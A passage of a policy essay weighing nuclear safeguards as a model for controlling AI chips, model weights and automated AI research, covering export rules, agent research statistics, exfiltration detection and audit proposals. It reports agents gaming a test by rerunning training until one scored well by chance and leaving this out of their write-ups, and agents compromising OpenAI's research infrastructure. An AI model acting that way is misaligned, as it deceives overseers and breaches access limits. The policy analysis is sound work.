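Other cases resemble Khan's network, with obscure companies ordering more than they could plausibly use. A Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing orders with local electricity supplies might have exposed this early. Grunewald also relays a report, based on two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If the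 report is right, that is about six times the roughly 40,000 H200 chips that Grunewald thinks entered mainland China legally after the United States allowed those sales in December 2025.

American policy has been unsteady. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader licensing scheme that had never come into practical use. Seven months later the government let Nvidia sell China some of the chips it had been trying to withhold.

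Until recently the rules also left a large gap, because a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a foreign data centre without breaking the law. Uranium has no equivalent of this, since nobody can enrich it over the internet. The Commerce Department moved to close the gap in November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main changes:

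- Exporters need a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
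- Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.
- The remote-access rule does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

The last exemption is meant to separate dangerous from ordinary use based on what the customer does with the chips, which will be hard to check from outside the data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences. China has warned of countermeasures. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

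Location checks could help against smuggling. A chip exchanges signals with computers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Ansari thinks software versions of this, like a chip registry, need engineering work but no fundamental research. Meters that count a chip's calculations would take longer, with one estimate Ansari cites giving 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for them to spread widely enough. Ansari would settle for the IAEA's standard, under which tampering can be possible as long as it leaves evidence. The meters may still arrive too late to matter if China or another producer ends the present concentration of chip manufacturing within the decade.

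The controls have had some effect. Chinese companies have had to pay smugglers, rent chips remotely or settle for weaker ones, and they would presumably have bought far more without the rules. But so far the controls look more like the suppliers' attempts to block Pakistan's nuclear purchases than like safeguards on a declared stock of plutonium. They delay purchases and raise their cost, and outsiders often learn only years later where the goods went.

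### Is it the wrong comparison?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them in large numbers, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The article also argues that AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. It adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while a country with slightly weaker AI than its rivals still gets most of the benefit.

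Part of this contrast depends on an overly favorable view of nuclear control. The article describes nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but uranium ore has not been scarce enough for that kind of control since the 1950s, and Khan's customers smuggled too. The critics say export controls give governments time and governments then have to decide how to use it, which is also true of Pakistan and Libya.

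Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that chips are a finite physical input and that governments can use them to limit who builds the most advanced models, but they argue that the similarity ends there. In their view, AI lacks the clear line between civil and military use that nuclear programmes have, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading.

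They overstate the first point. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan's fuel plants serve one, and Iran's centrifuges were neither clearly peaceful nor clearly military. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and no comparable measurement separates harmless AI research from dangerous research. The second point is much stronger, and Sastry and colleagues largely concede it.

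Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the precedent, but not to adopt it. Anyone who proposes to treat chips like uranium still has to explain how inspectors would cope when the quantity of chips that is dangerous keeps changing.

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than technology. They suggest that governments notify one another before large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. AI Frontiers instead recommends technical standards like those that govern aviation. Both ideas are compatible with chip controls, and notification would probably need them, because a government that receives no notice has to decide whether to believe that no run is planned. If it knew where the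 large data centres were and roughly how many chips they held, it would at least know which ones to ask about.

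## Models, ideas and research work: what AI research automation offers to control

Besides chips, a company that wants to automate its AI research needs a capable model, methods for training the next one, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A government that doubted whether chip controls would last could try to control one of these instead. None of them is much like fissile material, but very few companies have the strongest models, and those companies keep records that outsiders could inspect.

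### What agents do at the leading companies

The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

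The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work. OpenAI says the agents still perform unevenly.

People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement. When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, some of the credit for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

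Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

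Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its result.

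*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because agents can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments while people supply most of the ideas, and because newer models have since replaced the ones that did worst. Research can evidently speed up a good deal before it is fully automated, which makes it hard to say which stage a control should aim to prevent.

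### Could researchers manage without a frontier model?

Automating AI research requires a capable model, but not a particular one. OpenAI saw this in August, when it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59.2% over the following week, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

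This was one week at one company, and OpenAI did not report whether the replacement work was as useful. Still, it suggests that a rule against one model would mostly move research to other models.

Some of those other models are free to download. The best of these, mostly from Chinese companies, were some months behind the leading commercial models in late 2026. Suppose the gap is seven months and an outside team could use its agents as well as OpenAI does. By OpenAI's figures, the team's agents would complete about 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%. That would seriously handicap a company trying to lead the field, but it would matter much less to a team willing to make the same progress later.

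Ideas are even harder to withhold than models. The method in Epoch AI's test came from a published paper. Companies keep their best methods secret, and the test suggests that this secrecy has some value, because even agents that knew the published method could not fully reproduce its results. But researchers take what they know to new employers, and others may work out the same method independently, as the physicists at Livermore did with a bomb design.

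### Why the books balance after a theft

Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the inventory. Someone who steals a model copies its weights and leaves the original in place. The table applies the formula for material unaccounted for (MUF) to both thefts, ignoring measurement error.

| | Opening inventory | Receipts | Recorded shipments | Closing inventory | MUF |
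|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium store, after a theft of 8 kg | 200 kg | 0 | 0 | 192 kg | 8 kg |
| Server with one set of weights, after someone copies it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Inspectors could count every authorised copy of the weights each day and never notice that someone else had one too. Better measurement would not help, because the balance for the weights is already exact.

An AI company can monitor the data leaving its data centre, much as a plutonium plant uses radiation detectors at its doorways. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, would take about 22 hours to copy out at 100 megabits a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit a second, copying takes about three months, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing. But an employee with a storage drive could avoid the network, and the limit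 has to be high enough to let through the text that customers pay for.

A stolen model also cannot be recovered in any useful sense. Police who find stolen plutonium can weigh it to see whether any is still missing, but they can't tell from a stolen copy of a model's weights how many others exist. The IAEA had this problem in Libya, where it could account for the centrifuges but not for copies of Khan's electronic files. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, so chip controls offer some protection after a theft.

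### Telling AI research from ordinary software work

An agent that repairs a slow data pipeline does much the same work whether the pipeline is used to train a new model or to send out electricity bills. AI companies also use agents for most kinds of work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

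OpenAI has nevertheless sorted its agents' work by purpose. It used Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown noticeably. OpenAI could sort the work this way because it had the agents' output and knew that the users belonged to its research organisation. Someone watching the data centre from outside would have neither the output nor this information about the users.

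Software can sometimes detect model training from its use of power, networks and chips. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the data came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise the work. Even a perfect classifier would reveal only that someone was training a model, not whether a person or an AI agent had designed the training.

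A company's products also reveal little about how much AI is speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds models that the company has not released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Reprocessing, by contrast, releases krypton-85, which instruments can sometimes detect from another country.

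Separating research from ordinary use may be easier than detecting research. A rule could apply to the research departments of the largest AI developers and not to their customers, regardless of what the agents are writing. A company might get around the rule by moving researchers into a product team, but an inspector with access to the staff list could probably notice a large move.

### Is there a 20% line for research?

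Such a rule would still need a limit comparable to the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium, and several measures might provide one. Google, for example, has defined critical levels for the automation and acceleration of machine-learning research, and the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as "not reached", according to FutureSearch.

| Measure | Latest figure | Who produces it | Main weakness |
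|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | The company | Claude supplied some of the ratings |
| Success at two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% (OpenAI, October 2026) | The company | Researchers changed the mix of tasks |
| Speed of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times (Anthropic) | METR, from company data | The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks |
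| Critical levels for research automation | Not reached (Google) | The company | The company sets the levels and judges its own models |

A threshold for AI research would not have to mark a sudden change in danger, since the 20% enrichment line for uranium doesn't either. But competent laboratories get practically the same result when they measure the same uranium sample, and measures of AI research are not that consistent. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers.

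Some tests of AI capabilities are also nearing the limit of what they can measure, whereas the equipment that measures uranium enrichment does not have this problem as the uranium gets closer to weapons grade. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

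Bodkin and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on its published measures at which it would limit the work. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define an effective red line. One argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people worry about.

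That objection is largely right about a single number, but several rough measures could still support a decision. If tasks completed, agents' share of the work and speed of improvement all rose sharply together, a government would have good reason to look more closely. Its judgement would be open to dispute, unlike the fact that uranium enriched to 60% is above 20%.

### A handful of companies

The small number of companies with the strongest models is the closest match to the nuclear case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so one small organisation was able to deal with much of the industry. METR's team at Anthropic later that year was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice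 as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days, almost three times the yearly ceiling for routine inspection of a reactor under the standard safeguards agreement, but there are far fewer of these companies than reactors.

All four companies have their headquarters in the United States, so one government could require the same records from each. The IAEA has never had that kind of authority over a state. US authority would not extend to developers in China, and monitoring them would again require an agreement between governments. The number of companies may also grow if training a strong model requires fewer chips in the future.

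The nuclear suppliers in London agreed on how to treat their customers, whereas AI companies would have to restrain their own research while competing with one another. That is closer to what the Baruch Plan would have required of the United States and the Soviet Union.

### How much warning would outsiders get?

The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state needs 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, and 3 to 12 months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. AI research automation has also advanced within months. Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, and OpenAI's success rate at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

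Mowshowitz relays the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The record is short, so the extrapolation could easily be wrong. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge it. If the forecast is right, outsiders in November 2026 had about as much time as the IAEA allows for detecting diversion of low-enriched uranium.

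They would probably get less use out of it. The IAEA counts its conversion times from the removal of material, an event that inspectors can look for. Research automation has no such event, and checking it takes longer than companies take to replace their models. Newer models came out while Epoch AI was still writing up its test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, whereas the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of HEU within a month.

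Acceleration also makes a fixed schedule of checks less useful. If research moves twice as fast, a yearly review has to cover progress that used to take two years. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so rules that take effect only at release come too late to give any warning of research automation.

### What could take the place of accountancy

Governments can look for evidence of what AI companies are doing, even though they cannot weigh research as they can fissile material. Most of that evidence depends on the companies' cooperation, just as nuclear safeguards depend on the cooperation of states.

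| Substitute | Nearest nuclear practice | Dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Guards and locks at a plant | The company does the work, and has its own reasons to do it well |
| Records of how researchers use agents | A plant's operating records | The company keeps them and decides who sees them, unless a law says otherwise |
| Published measures of automation | A state's declaration | The company chooses the measures and calculates them |
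| Outside audits | IAEA inspections | The company grants access and has so far controlled what auditors can publish |
| Whistleblowers | Informants and defectors | None, though the company can make speaking out costly |

Securing a model's weights protects against theft but does not restrain the company that holds them. Weight security may also have to protect against the company's own models. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

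Records of AI agents' work could be the most useful substitute, just as old plant records were the IAEA's best evidence in South Africa. An AI company's logs can show which model did a task, for whom, when and at what cost. Auditors could compare the logs with electricity use and chip spending, which are harder to falsify consistently. They would also have to make sure that nobody had altered the logs, and they could not do so by dating the ink, as the IAEA did with the South African records.

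Published measures are less reliable when no outsider checks them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

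METR (2026) had already concluded that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because of the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that only readers with access to non-public evidence could check some parts of that report.

METR's later assessment is the closest thing yet to a safeguards inspection of AI research. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and about fifteen employees gave interviews. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for some of the analysis. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered especially informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

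According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This concern is reasonable, because competitors could copy whatever had made Anthropic's research faster. Government inspectors could read the full evidence and keep it secret, as the IAEA does with much of what it learns from states. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would make disclosure compulsory. A company can currently end a voluntary audit whenever it likes, and Iran has shown that even a treaty obligation does not guarantee access.

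Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that a company cannot simply shut off. They mattered a great deal in nuclear history; for example, an insider exposed Taiwan's secret plutonium plant. Hundreds of people at an AI company may know how much of the research is done by AI agents, and some would probably speak up if the company lied about it.

But automation may weaken this source, because employees can report only what they know, and researchers are reading less of what the agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In a heavily automated laboratory, the logs might contain evidence of a serious problem that no employee had seen.

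### Proposals and rules

AI companies have asked for some regulation. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). METR wants regular outside assessments across the industry of the risks from companies' internal use of AI.

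Existing rules provide little independent checking. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power used in training, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

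Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that does not require measuring automation. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would have to understand the design and the code thoroughly, but would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release models.

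This would slow research to a pace that people can follow, and an oral examination is harder to fake than a survey. It might not stop a dangerous acceleration, because a team could understand every step and still move too fast for anyone outside to respond. The auditors would also need to be nearly as expert as the people they examine, and most such experts work for the companies.

Another proposal, from Lifland and colleagues, would cap the computing power a company can spend on making models more capable and require a delay before it uses a new model for AI research. The delay would provide warning time. If a company had to wait six months, auditors could test the model before it helped build its successor. They would need access to the company's logs to confirm that nobody had started using the model for research early.
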